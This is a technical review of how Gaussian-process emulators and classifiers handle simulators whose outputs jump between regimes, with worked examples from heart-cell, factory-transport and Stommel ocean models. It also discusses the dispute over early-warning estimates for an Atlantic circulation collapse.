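Crilly, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Double Emulator*, did compare the two approaches, on a related problem. Their simulator models the corrosion of uranium in water vapour. The output is the concentration of metal remaining at a given place and time, and it sits at its minimum over about 65% of the input space. A classifier estimates the probability p that the output is above the minimum, and a GP trained only on runs above the minimum predicts its value there. The overall prediction is

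(1 − p) × minimum + p × GP prediction

They first tested this double emulator on an artificial function with eight inputs and 200 training runs. Its advantage over a single GP grew as the function reached its minimum more abruptly. When the function levelled off gently, the double emulator did little or no better, and it could do worse when the minimum covered 80% of the input space, which left only about 40 runs for its regression GP. A perfect classifier didn't consistently help in those cases, so the shortage of runs seems to have mattered more than errors in the boundary.

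The double emulator gave better probabilistic predictions than the single GP on the uranium simulator with 300 to 500 training runs, although its mean predictions sometimes had very large errors. This is only indirect evidence about the heart cell, because the artificial function was continuous even at its most abrupt. Still, the trend suggests that a true jump would favour the classifier more.

### The quinidine test

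A safety study may need the emulator most near a boundary, and its average performance on random inputs is a poor guide to its performance there. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested it on quinidine, a heart drug that blocks the hERG channel. They generated 2,000 plausible pairs of IC50 and Hill coefficient from laboratory data and calculated the hERG factor for each pair at two concentrations, with the other channels unblocked.

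At 0.3 micromolar, which blocks about half of the current, the emulator classified every sample correctly. At 3 micromolar, which blocks about 85%, most samples were close to the boundary between normal firing and failure to repolarise. In the simulator, 548 of the 2,000 samples failed to repolarise, and the emulator identified 477 of them.

The 71 errors are 3.55% of all samples. All of them are failing cells that the emulator classed as normal, so it missed about 13% of the dangerous cases. It then predicted a duration for each, and the regression GP's error bars didn't show that these predictions were unreliable, because its variance fell in that stretch of inputs.

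All the errors were in the same direction because only one input varied. With the other three fixed, the boundary is a single value of the hERG factor. The emulator estimated that value slightly too low, so it misclassified every sample between its estimate and the true value.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend running the simulator itself wherever the certainty score is below a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9. This should catch many of the errors, since the two regimes had almost equal probabilities near the boundary. Even simulating all 2,000 samples would take less than an hour here. They also suggest adding the extra runs to the training data, though they didn't explore this.

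### Why neighbouring labels should agree

Kimpton, Challenor and Williamson (2020), in *Classification of Computer Models with Labelled Outputs*, object that standard classifiers treat the labels at neighbouring inputs as independent draws once their probabilities are known. They give the example of a line that runs from ice sheet to ocean, with exactly one edge somewhere between two known points. Near the middle of the gap, each location has a probability of about one half of being ice, so independent draws would produce a random mixture of ice and ocean instead of a single edge.

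Their own classifier also uses a latent GP, but no squashing function. The sign of the latent function determines the label, so every draw gives a complete map with sharp boundaries. They tested it on an example with one input variable, where the true boundary was at 7 and the nearest runs were at 6 and 8. The estimated boundary was 7.4, with an interval that covered roughly the whole gap between those runs, as it should.

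The objection affects totals but not the individual predictions of Ghosh and colleagues, who choose the most probable regime instead of drawing one at random. Suppose 200 samples are spread evenly over a stretch of the input, and a single boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The expected number of failures is 100. The standard deviation would be about 6 if the labels were independent, but with a single boundary it is about 58, because a shift in the boundary changes many labels at once. An error of 71, as in the quinidine test, would be almost impossible with independent labels but unremarkable with a single boundary. Kimpton and colleagues concede that logistic regression, a standard classifier, works reasonably well if the user needs only averages.

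They also show that a constant prior mean can create a regime that no run supports. Beyond the outermost runs, the latent function drifts back towards the mean and may cross zero on the way. They recommend a mean that slopes in one direction when an expert expects only one boundary, so that the latent function moves further from zero at the edges.

### Tipping points in an ocean model

Fitting a separate emulator to each regime predates the heart-cell study. Caiado and Goldstein (2015), in *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex physical systems modelled by computer simulators*, applied it to a model that represents the Atlantic as four boxes of water. They varied two inputs, a freshwater flow and the strength of the ocean's heat exchange with the atmosphere. Depending on these inputs, the overturning circulation either persists or collapses, and they could only find out which by running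 the model until it settled. Of their first 50 runs, 28 persisted and 22 collapsed, and they fitted one emulator to each group.

They then tried to predict from the early part of a run how it would end. They used history matching, which discards every input whose predicted output is too far from the observations, usually by more than three standard deviations. Nobody knows in advance which regime an input belongs to, so they compared both emulators' predictions for it with the observations. In one example, they used observations at times 5, 15, 25 and 35 of a run that ended at time 1,000, and added new simulator runs along the way. By time 35 they had ruled out most of the inputs that lead to collapse, and one more round of runs eliminated the rest.

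Near the boundary, it took much longer to tell which outcome would occur. Caiado and Goldstein repeated the exercise on 500 simulated histories, and in some they could not rule out either outcome until about when the system would have reached its bifurcation. They conclude that if the real circulation were heading for collapse from close to the boundary, observers would probably not be able to tell until the collapse was inevitable. Their emulators had been trained on examples of both outcomes, so the difficulty came from how similar the early histories were.

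### Labels, cheap runs and access to every regime

The heart-cell emulator worked under favourable conditions. Ghosh and colleagues knew in advance that there were three regimes, and the simulator labelled every run with its regime. Without those labels, they would have had to infer the regimes from jumps in the output.

Each run also took only 1.6 seconds. If each had taken a day, 5,000 runs in sequence would have taken almost 14 years. A faster but less accurate version of the simulator can sometimes supply part of the information. Sahli Costabal and colleagues model the slow simulator's latent function as a multiple of the fast one's plus a correction, which has its own GP. They used this to predict when an extra stimulus would trigger an arrhythmia in simulated heart tissue. With 50 training samples, their classifier reached an F1 score of 99.6%, against 74.1% for one that used only the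 slow simulator. The F1 score combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds.

Finally, all three regimes lay within the range of inputs that Ghosh and colleagues could run, so the classifier had examples of each. Caiado and Goldstein note that examples of each regime are easy to find if the simulator takes little compute and no regime is small compared with the others. If a regime fills 1% of the input space, 500 random runs have a 0.7% chance of missing it entirely. If it fills 0.1%, the chance is 61%. No number of runs will find a regime that lies entirely beyond the inputs anyone can run.

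## A factory transport simulator whose jumps carry no labels

The heart-cell simulator returned an error code whenever a cell failed, so every run was labelled with its regime. Many simulators return only a number, including one that models the automated vehicles that carry material around a semiconductor factory. Its output is the average transport time, including the wait for a vehicle. Its four inputs are the vehicles' speed, their acceleration, the minimum distance between them and how far the system searches for an empty one. Transport time is usually low, but it rises suddenly when the vehicles work near capacity. A statistician who wants to model the congested and uncongested regimes separately has to infer each run's regime from the transport times alone.

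### The jump GP

*Jump Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions* (Park, 2022) presents a method for data of this kind, the jump GP. For each new input, the jump GP takes the nearest runs, about 25, and estimates which lie on the same side of any boundary as the new input. It predicts from those runs alone, without dividing up the whole input space.

Each neighbour has an unknown label Z, which is 1 if it lies on the same side and 0 if it doesn't. Within the neighbourhood, the boundary is a straight line or a quadratic curve, and the probability π that Z = 1 rises smoothly from one side of it to the other. Outputs on the same side follow a GP plus noise. Outputs on the other side could be anything, so the model gives them a constant density U, equal to the normal density 2.5 noise standard deviations from the mean. For a neighbour with output y, the probability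 of being on the same side is

P(Z = 1) = πN / (πN + (1 − π)U)

where N is the normal density of y around the GP's current fit. Suppose π is one half. A neighbour whose output is one standard deviation from the fit then has a 93% probability of being on the same side. At four standard deviations, the probability is below 1%.

The labels and the fit depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between them. It starts from a rough boundary, labels the neighbours, refits the boundary and the GP, and repeats until the results settle. This is a form of expectation maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit models with unobserved labels.

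Even a long, winding boundary usually has a simple shape within a small area, so a line or a quadratic curve can be enough. In Park's tests with two inputs, the quadratic version labelled more than 95% of neighbours correctly in most settings. The straight line failed where a thin region lay between two others, because a single line can't separate it from both. Far from any boundary, the jump GP kept all the neighbours and did about as well as an ordinary local GP.

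### Turning clusters into an extra input

Estimating everything jointly is complicated, so Flowers and colleagues, in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, split the task into separate steps that standard software can do. They illustrate them with a sine wave that rises by 10 between x = 50 and x = 70:

Y(x) = sin(x) + 10 if 50 ≤ x < 70, and sin(x) otherwise

They evaluated this function at 100 inputs. An ordinary GP smooths over both jumps, as it did with the step function, and fits the sine wave as noise.

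The first step clusters the outputs without using the inputs. Every output lies either between −1 and 1 or between 9 and 11. Flowers and colleagues fit a mixture of two Gaussian distributions by EM and label each run with the more probable one.

They then train a classifier to predict the label from x. The task is now the same as for the heart cell, except that the labels are estimates. The classifier's probability p(x) that an input x belongs to the upper level is near 0 for most inputs below 50, near 1 between the jumps and near 0 beyond 70.

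Next, they add p(x) as a second input, so that the kernel measures distance in both x and p. Suppose the length-scale is 2 for x and 0.3 for p. The runs at 49 and 51 would have a correlation of 0.61 based on x alone. If p is 0.1 at one and 0.9 at the other, the correlation falls to 0.02. The runs at 45 and 47, where p is near 0, keep a correlation of about 0.61. This has much the same effect as warping the input, but the user doesn't have to specify the jump's location or the boundary's shape.

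A single GP with the extra input follows the jumps but still misses much of the wave. The last step therefore fits a separate local GP for each prediction. To choose how many neighbouring runs to use, the algorithm finds the run nearest to the new input, hides its output and predicts it from that run's n nearest neighbours, for every n from 12 to 160. It then uses the n with the smallest squared error. In an example with two inputs, and without the extra input p, this procedure chose 43 neighbours at a point well inside a region and 14 near a boundary. Adding p also changes the neighbourhood's shape, because runs across the boundary now count as further away. On the sine wave, the full method is almost exact, and its error bars are wider only near the jumps.

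### Benchmarks and the transport data

Flowers and colleagues compared this modular jump GP with the original jump GP, a global GP and two kinds of local GP. They repeatedly trained each method on a random 90% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The global GP could not handle the largest dataset.

| Data | Inputs | Runs | Trials in which the modular jump GP had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
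| Phantom (artificial, curved boundaries) | 2 | 10,201 | 96 of 100 |
| Star (artificial, angular boundary) | 2 | 10,201 | 76 of 100 |
| Modified Michalewicz (artificial, flat area raised by 0.5) | 4 | 100,000 | 27 of 30 |
| Factory transport | 4 | 9,503 | 95 of 100 |

On Phantom, with a training grid of 25 by 25 runs and outputs scaled from 0 to 1, the modular jump GP had a root mean square error of 0.121, 22% lower than the global GP's 0.154. On the transport data, the modular version did best in almost every trial, but only by a small margin. The two clusters of transport times overlap, so some of the labels are probably wrong. The runs are also sparse for four inputs, and the nearest run can be too far away to be a good guide to neighbourhood size. Local GPs did worse than a global one on this data, so Flowers and colleagues used a global GP for the last step.

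Transport time may not jump, either. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time in the system is the service time divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. The average is therefore twice the service time at 50% of capacity, ten times at 90% and twenty times at 95%. The curve is steep near capacity but continuous. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates*, describe the transport boundary as smooth. Their neural network, which does not look for a boundary, had an error of 0.024 on these data, compared with 0.027 for the modular jump GP.

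### Trees and axis-aligned cuts

A treed GP splits the input space at some value of one input, splits the pieces again the same way, and fits a separate GP in each final piece. This suits a threshold that depends on one input at a time, such as a minimum vehicle speed. A diagonal boundary is much harder because the splits can only approximate it with a staircase. A staircase of k equal steps along the diagonal of a square puts 1/(4k) of the area on the wrong side. Reducing that to 1% takes 25 steps and about 50 rectangles, so 1,000 runs would average 20 per rectangle.

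Park compared the jump GP with a treed GP on three sets of real measurements. The numbers are mean squared errors.

| Data | Observations | Jump GP, straight boundary | Jump GP, quadratic boundary | Local GP | Treed GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion current | 10,153 | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.972 | 1.157 |
| Electron microscope image | 17,519 | 0.150 | 0.156 | 0.195 | 0.224 |
| Carbon nanotube yield | 52 | 0.894 | 1.052 | 1.540 | 1.013 |

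The jump GP with a straight boundary had 46% less error than the treed GP on corrosion, 33% less on the image and 12% less on nanotubes. The treed GP had more error than an ordinary local GP on the two large datasets, so partitioning the data poorly can be worse than not partitioning it at all. With only 52 observations, the jump GP with a quadratic boundary did worse than the treed GP, probably because it had too many coefficients for so few data.

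### Measuring the jump and choosing new runs

Jump GPs work with whatever runs already exist. If the statistician can keep running the simulator, searching for the boundary directly may take much less computation. Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2014), in *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations*, begin by measuring the jump at a few places with polynomial annihilation, which combines neighbouring outputs using weights that cancel any smooth trend. Suppose a function rises by 3 per unit and also jumps by 10 between x = 1 and x = 2, so its outputs at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 3 and 16. The combination f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) equals 10, the size of the jump. Without the jump, the outputs would be 0, 3 and 6, and the combination would be zero.

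The algorithm uses the measured jumps to label the runs around them by which side of the jump they are on. It then fits a boundary to the labels with a support vector machine and places new runs close to that boundary. To label a new run, it compares the run's output with those of two nearby labeled runs, one from each side, and copies the label of the one whose output is more similar. The label can be wrong if outputs on one side vary by more than half the size of the jump over the distance between the new run and its neighbor.

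On a model of a genetic switch with four varying parameters, the method needed about 127 runs to classify 99% of inputs correctly. An older method that walks along the boundary in small steps needed 31,379, and one that divides the space into ever smaller boxes needed 91,250. The boundary was almost flat, so a few points were enough to describe it. A winding boundary would reduce the advantage. In a test with 20 inputs, only three of which affected the jump, the method needed about 475 runs to reach 93% accuracy near the boundary, compared with roughly 10,000 for the boundary-walking method.

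These numbers measure only how well the method locates the boundary. *A learning method for the approximation of discontinuous functions for stochastic simulations* (Gorodetsky, 2012) added the second stage, which fits a separate GP in each region. The thesis tested boundary detection with up to 11 inputs and tested the complete method on shock waves and the ignition of hydrogen.

Gorodetsky and Marzouk also considered using cross-validation to decide when to stop but found it inadequate because the labelled runs cluster around the parts of the boundary that the search has already located.

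### Models that form no boundary

Adjetey and She (2025), in *Mind the Jumps*, treat neighbours from the wrong side of a jump as outliers. Their robust local GP gives each neighbour an adjustment to its output and forces most adjustments to be zero. The rest absorb the outputs that don't fit, so those neighbours have less influence on the prediction. Adjetey and She report high accuracy on the same three kinds of data Park used and say the method can handle 500 inputs, whereas earlier methods rarely went beyond 10. But the approach should work best when most neighbours are on the right side, which is often not the case in a narrow region.

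Polson and Sokolov's network takes an input x and a number τ between 0 and 1, and returns the τ-quantile of the output, the value that the output stays below with probability τ. During training, the loss is τ per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, underestimates are penalized nine times as heavily as overestimates, which pushes the prediction up to the 90% quantile. Near a jump, the low quantiles can stay at the output level on one side while the high quantiles move to the level on the other, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

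The comparisons use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole predictive distribution, so lower is better. On artificial functions with a jump of 13, noise with a standard deviation of 2 and 1,600 training points, the network's score was 11% better than an ordinary GP's with two inputs and 26% better with four, but an ordinary GP is a weak baseline for such functions. On Phantom, with about 9,000 training points, the network scored 0.031, worse than the modular jump GP's 0.010.

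Polson and Sokolov then borrowed the first steps of the modular jump GP. They clustered the outputs, trained a classifier and gave the network the classifier's probability as an extra input. The score on Phantom improved to 0.009. On Star it improved from 0.045 to 0.013, better than the modular jump GP's 0.024. This is good evidence for finding the boundary first, because doing so helped even a model without a smooth kernel. The benefit depended on the classifier's accuracy, however. With a classifier that was 82% accurate instead of 99.98%, the score on Phantom was 0.024 rather than 0.009.

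The network was also much faster on large datasets. It trained on 90,000 Michalewicz runs in under half an hour on a graphics processor, while Polson and Sokolov judged the modular jump GP infeasible at 48 hours or more, though Flowers and colleagues had run 30 trials of that size with a random forest, a faster classifier. GPs still did better on some smooth functions. With 500 runs of a satellite drag simulator, a deep GP's error was 0.97% and the network's was 1.19%.

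### Where partitioning does worse

Every partition leaves fewer runs for each fit, and extra inputs make the shortage worse. If 10,000 runs are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that holds 25 of them spans 5% of each input's range with two inputs, 22% with four and 55% with ten. A neighbourhood that covers half of each range is no longer local, and the boundary inside it may not be simple. Extra inputs also add coefficients. With ten inputs, a linear boundary has 11 and a quadratic one has 66, more than the 25 runs available to fit it. *Deep Jump Gaussian Processes for Surrogate Modeling of High-Dimensional Piecewise Continuous Functions* (Xu and Park, 2025) projects the inputs onto a few combinations of them before fitting a jump GP, which helps only if the output depends on a few combinations.

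The modular jump GP also assumes exactly two output levels. If the outputs were near 0, 10 and 20, grouping them into two clusters would merge two of the levels, and the classifier would miss the boundary between them. Flowers and colleagues suggest adding one input for each additional level but did not test this.

Even two regimes can be impossible to separate by output alone. Suppose the output climbs steadily from 0 to 10, drops to 5 and climbs again to 15. Outputs between 5 and 10 occur on both sides of the drop, so clustering the outputs cannot assign them all to the correct regime. The jump GP and polynomial annihilation are more likely to separate the regimes because they compare runs with nearby inputs.

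The method can also make the opposite error and find a boundary where none exists. A mixture of two Gaussians always returns two components, even when the outputs lie on a straight line. The classifier would then learn a sharp boundary near the middle of the line, where there is no jump. This does limited harm in the modular jump GP, because p(x) is only an extra input and the fit can give it a long length-scale, which removes most of its effect. Fitting a separate regression on each side would do more harm, because neither could use the other's runs.

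### When no run has reached the second level

If the statistician had run the sine wave only at inputs below 50, every output would lie between −1 and 1. The mixture would still return two clusters, but they would probably be the upper and lower halves of the wave, because a sine wave's values concentrate near its peaks and troughs. The classifier would learn where the peaks are. Its training data would be the same whether the function jumped at 50 or never jumped.

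The other methods would do no better. The jump GP would have no neighbours on the upper level to exclude, polynomial annihilation would find no jump to measure, and the quantile network would learn quantiles between −1 and 1.

The transport data don't have this problem because some runs pushed the vehicles close to capacity. A forecaster whose models all score near chance has no such runs, and even one would help a great deal. For the sine wave, a single run at x = 55 would return 9.0. That would reveal the upper level and its approximate height and place the jump between 50 and 55, but it would not reveal the drop at 70.

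## An ocean circulation model whose smooth equations produce a jump

Observations from one side of a jump can sometimes locate it, if a measurable quantity changes smoothly up to the boundary. The classic small example is the ocean circulation model in *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow* (Stommel, 1961), in which water moves between two vessels that differ in temperature and salinity. The equations contain no step, but a slight increase in fresh water can make the flow collapse and reverse.

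### Two boxes of water

One box represents the warm, salty ocean near the equator and the other the cold, fresher ocean near the pole. Cold water is dense, so the temperature difference drives a circulation in which surface water flows towards the pole and sinks. The salinity difference opposes this circulation, because fresher water is less dense. The circulation also carries salt towards the pole, so if extra fresh water weakens it, less salt arrives, the polar box becomes fresher, and the circulation weakens further.

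Stommel was mostly interested in cases where salinity adjusts more slowly than temperature. If temperature adjusts so fast that its difference is effectively fixed, the model reduces, in suitable units, to

q = 1 − S

dS/dt = F − |q| S

Here q is the flow, S is the salinity difference and F is the freshwater forcing. The 1 is the constant push from temperature. The term |q|S is the rate at which flow in either direction evens out the salinity.

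The system is steady when F = |q|S. For a positive flow, replacing S with 1 − q gives q² − q + F = 0, which has two solutions:

q = (1 ± √(1 − 4F)) / 2

The larger solution is the strong-flow state, which is stable. The smaller one is unstable, so any disturbance pushes the system away from it. The two solutions approach each other as F rises and meet at F = 0.25, where q = 0.5. Neither exists at higher F. This is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The only steady state left has a reversed flow, q = (1 − √(1 + 4F)) / 2, which is about −0.21 at F = 0.25. The flow therefore drops from 0.5 to about −0.21. Reducing F slightly doesn't undo the collapse, because the reversed state is stable for every positive F.

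Interest in the model grew in the mid-1980s, when oceanographers found multiple steady states in much more realistic simulators, according to *A Journey Through the Reception History of a Key Oceanographic Publication*, from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology.

### A straight line beneath the jump

Rearranging the strong-flow solution gives

(2q − 1)² = 1 − 4F

The flow q falls along a curve that steepens towards the boundary, but (2q − 1)² falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the boundary.

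| Forcing F | Flow q | (2q − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.887 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.724 | 0.20 |
| 0.24 | 0.600 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.00 |

Suppose a forecaster has only the first two rows, both from the same side of the boundary. The transformed values are 0.60 and 0.20, so the line falls by 0.40 for each 0.10 increase in forcing and reaches zero at F = 0.25, which is exactly where the boundary lies.

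A GP fitted to q itself does much worse. With a squared exponential kernel, a length-scale of 0.1 and a constant mean estimated from the same two observations, it predicts a flow of 0.71 at F = 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The true flow there is −0.24, more than nine standard deviations lower. A straight line through the two values of q isn't much better, since it doesn't reach zero until F = 0.64.

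However, the forecaster needed to know which transformation to use. Someone who knew only that the transition was a fold would have to estimate the boundary's position, the flow at the boundary and the steepness of the curve, which takes at least three observations. The straight line also does not show what happens after the jump. The value of −0.21 comes from the reversed state, which is absent from the data.

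Measurement errors matter more when the observations are further from the boundary. If each value of q could be off by 0.01 in either direction, observations at 0.10 and 0.20 would put the boundary between 0.24 and 0.26. Observations at 0.02 and 0.05 with the same errors would put it anywhere from 0.17 to 0.60.

### Emulating the model's output

Stommel's model runs almost instantly, so researchers can test an emulator against its true output across the whole input space. In *An extreme non-linear example of the use of emulators with simulators*, Tokmakian, Challenor and Andrianakis (2010) kept the temperature equation and varied the starting temperature and salinity differences. The forcing was fixed and both regimes were stable. The starting point determined whether the density difference that drives the flow settled near −1.07 or near 0.2, so the jump occurs at the boundary between two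 sets of starting points, not at a bifurcation.

The researchers first fitted an ordinary smooth GP emulator with a linear mean to 9 runs. They then added 10 runs in the part of the input space where the output seemed to change steeply, and refitting to all 19 made the emulator much more accurate. A separate design with 39 runs gave a realistic map of the two regimes, but the emulator's uncertainty estimates were too small along one stretch of the boundary.

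They tested the 39-run emulator on 100 new points. The Mahalanobis distance, which should be close to the number of points, was about 10,000. When they removed the 19 points with errors above two standard deviations, it fell to 92.8 for the remaining 81. Removing points because of their errors is bound to improve the score, but the removed points lay around the jump, so the emulator's failure was local. A user could rely on the emulator in the middle of either regime, but anyone interested in the boundary would do better to fit each regime separately, as Caiado and Goldstein did with their four-box version of the model.

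### Searching the equations of motion

The steady flow jumps, but the rate of change dS/dt varies continuously with S and F, so an emulator of dS/dt avoids the discontinuity. Suppose F is 0.10 and dS/dt is measured at salinity differences of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, giving −0.0875, −0.15 and −0.0875. A parabola through these points has its minimum at S = 0.50. Forcing adds directly to the rate, so raising F by 0.15, to 0.25, would lift that minimum to zero. Above F = 0.25, the salinity difference keeps growing until the flow reverses. Three measurements at a single level of forcing, well below the boundary, are therefore enough to locate it.

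In *Active search for Bifurcations*, Psarellis, Sapsis and Kevrekidis (2024) turn this idea into a search algorithm for systems whose equations are unknown. They measure the rate of change at a few combinations of state and parameter and fit a GP to the results. The steady states are the points where the predicted rate is zero. At a fold, the derivative of the rate with respect to the state is also zero, so the algorithm searches the curve of steady states for the point where the squared derivative is smallest.

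The algorithm chooses each new measurement by Bayesian optimisation, which balances checking the best current guess against exploring uncertain regions. For every candidate, it computes the expected squared derivative minus a multiple of that estimate's uncertainty, and measures where the result is lowest. It refits the GP and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Because a curve of steady states doubles back at a fold, the algorithm treats the parameter as a function of the state rather than the reverse.

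The first test was a model of spruce budworm, a forest insect whose population can jump from low numbers to an outbreak. Starting from five measurements, the search quickly converged on the fold, and it remained accurate over 50 repeated searches. It also found a fold in a chemical reactor model and in a four-variable model of epileptic seizures. In a model of a chemical reaction, it found a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state starts to oscillate. For each of these models, the algorithm used formulas for the uncertainty of the derivative, which take far less computing time than estimating it from random draws of the GP.

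The last test was a reaction spreading through space, which takes 402 equations to simulate. Psarellis and colleagues reduced these to four variables using ten states they chose to represent the bifurcation diagram. Choosing those states required some knowledge of the answer, so this test is less convincing as a search for an unknown boundary.

The method also requires the user to put the system into a chosen state, often an unsteady one, and measure how it begins to change. This is easy with a simulator, but nobody can set the salinity of the real Atlantic.

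### Slower recovery as a warning

An observer who can't control a system can still watch how it recovers from disturbances. In the reduced Stommel model, a small disturbance to the strong-flow state shrinks at a rate of 2q − 1, so the straight line for (2q − 1)² shows the square of the recovery rate. Recovery takes longer as F rises, an effect called critical slowing down. The time a disturbance takes to fall to 37% of its initial size is 1.3 units at F = 0.10, 2.2 at 0.20 and 5 at 0.24.

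If random weather constantly disturbs the system, slower recovery has two visible effects. The variance of the fluctuations grows, because disturbances pile up before they fade, and so does the autocorrelation, the similarity between one measurement and the next. If the recovery rate is α, the measurements are a time Δt apart and the noise has strength σ, then approximately

variance = σ² / (2α)

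autocorrelation = exp(−α Δt)

An observer can estimate α from these without knowing the forcing. Researchers call a rise in either one an early-warning signal.

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses such signals to estimate a date for the collapse. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, which helps keep Western Europe mild. Instruments have monitored it continuously only since 2004, so the paper uses sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in for its strength, after subtracting twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming.

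They assumed that the circulation is approaching a fold and that whatever drives it there has changed at a steady rate since some starting date. α² then falls linearly with time, and the circulation reaches the boundary when α² reaches zero. They estimated α in a moving window of about 50 years. Both signals had risen clearly above their earlier range by about 1970. In the best fit, α² starts falling in 1924 and reaches zero in 2057.

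They also fitted the full model by maximum likelihood, which doesn't need a moving window. This gave a date of 2065 and let them test how much it depends on the correction for global warming.

| Multiple of global average subtracted | Estimated year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 (preferred) | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

They prefer to subtract twice the average because this best matches more direct estimates of the circulation. Subtracting it once, as earlier work did, delays the estimated collapse by 58 years. The estimate also changed before publication. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint of April 2023 gave 2069, with an interval of 2034 to 2128.

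To compute the intervals, they simulated 1,000 histories from their fitted model and re-estimated the date from each. This measures how much chance fluctuations could shift the date if the model is right. They acknowledge that it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Their main evidence for a fold is that the square-root curve fits the approach to collapse in several ocean simulators, although the location of the boundary varies widely between those simulators.

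### The dispute over the date

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, replied that no such date is reliable. They generated 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip. The records had a drifting average and were driven by red noise, in which each disturbance resembles the previous one, and this resemblance increased over time. The maximum likelihood method gave a finite collapse date for every record. A method that extrapolates autocorrelation gave one for about three quarters of them, and a third method, which allows for changing red noise, gave one for about half, as expected if its estimated trend were equally likely to go up or down.

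This is a strong objection to treating the date as evidence of a coming collapse, because the method assumes a collapse from the start. It is a weaker objection to the observed loss of stability, because a significance test on the trend would reject most of the third method's false alarms. Before estimating a date, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tested whether their signals had risen significantly, but changing noise can also cause such a rise.

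Ben-Yami and colleagues then examined systems that do approach a fold. When the noise was uncorrelated and the forcing grew steadily, maximum likelihood did better than the other two methods. Red noise with increasing correlation made the dates it predicted too early, while measurement errors that shrank over time, as they have in real ocean records, made them too late. A forcing that slowed down also biased the results. The logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen almost linearly since 1850, which supports the assumption that forcing grew steadily in the past, but it would continue to rise this way only under an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use.

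Other researchers have looked for better variables to measure. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a full climate model and found that the usual statistical signals depended on which stretch of the record they analysed. They propose tracking the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern edge, which is directly connected to the salt feedback. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that the Gulf Stream in a detailed ocean simulator moved 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Both signals rely on simulators that cross the boundary, so they use information from beyond it.

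Researchers still disagree about when the AMOC might collapse. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds declining stability in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and climate models. The models match the observed decline only at warming above the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that they overstate the circulation's stability and that a collapse could come much earlier than they project.

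In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) considers the current evidence for warning signals highly uncertain. In several simulators, the strength of the circulation shows no warning before the circulation collapses, because recovery from disturbances slows in only a few combinations of variables. A record that tracks the circulation's strength well may therefore be a poor choice for detecting warnings. In the real ocean, variability has also increased in some regions and decreased in others nearby.

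Lohmann also questions whether the boundary is a fold. In some box models of the Atlantic, the strong-flow state loses stability at a Hopf bifurcation first, and the recovery rate falls linearly, rather than its square. If the recovery rate were 1 − 4F, a forecaster who squared it at F = 0.10 and F = 0.20 and drew a straight line would put the boundary at 0.21 instead of 0.25. The error would be larger with observations further from the boundary. Even if recovery really is slowing, a forecaster can't tell from that alone whether the whole circulation will stop or only part of it.

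No past collapse happened under similar conditions, so none of these methods can be checked against one. The evidence seems good enough to treat a loss of stability as a serious possibility, but not to predict the year it would happen.

### Jumps that give little or no warning

Some systems jump before they reach the boundary. In the reduced Stommel model at F = 0.20, the salinity difference S has a stable equilibrium at 0.28 and an unstable one at 0.72. A pulse of fresh water that raises S by more than 0.45 causes a collapse, although the forcing is still below the bifurcation at F = 0.25. A forecaster using observations from before the pulse would locate the bifurcation correctly but could not predict when the pulse would come.

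Many small disturbances can have the same effect by chance. With Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's fitted values, the rise in variance is detectable in a 50-year window from about 60 years before the boundary. By about 20 years before the boundary, the average wait for a chance collapse has fallen to roughly 50 years, so the circulation may collapse before the estimated date. *Transition Probabilities of Noise-induced Transitions of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation* (Castellana, Baars and colleagues, 2019) estimates the probability of a partial or full collapse within a given period.

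A system that can't keep up with fast forcing may tip without ever crossing a bifurcation, and Lohmann lists Stommel's model among those in which this can happen. It can't happen in the one-equation version above if F only rises and stays below 0.25, because S then lags on the safe side. Fast forcing can also make the warning come too late. Lohmann simulated 10,000 noisy approaches to a fold under rapid forcing, and the variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after the system had crossed the boundary. The signal was weaker still in a single record, where the observer must also remove the trend.

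Detection time can be a problem even when the forcing is slow. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

Finally, some jumps have no smooth underlying quantity that an observer could measure. A pump with a thermal cut-out runs normally until it reaches the set temperature and then stops. At 70 degrees, its flow and its recovery from small disturbances are the same whether the cut-out is set to 80 degrees or 95. An observer could find the boundary only by checking the setting or by running the pump hot enough to trigger the cut-out.

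## Arithmetic in language models and the dispute over whether skills jump

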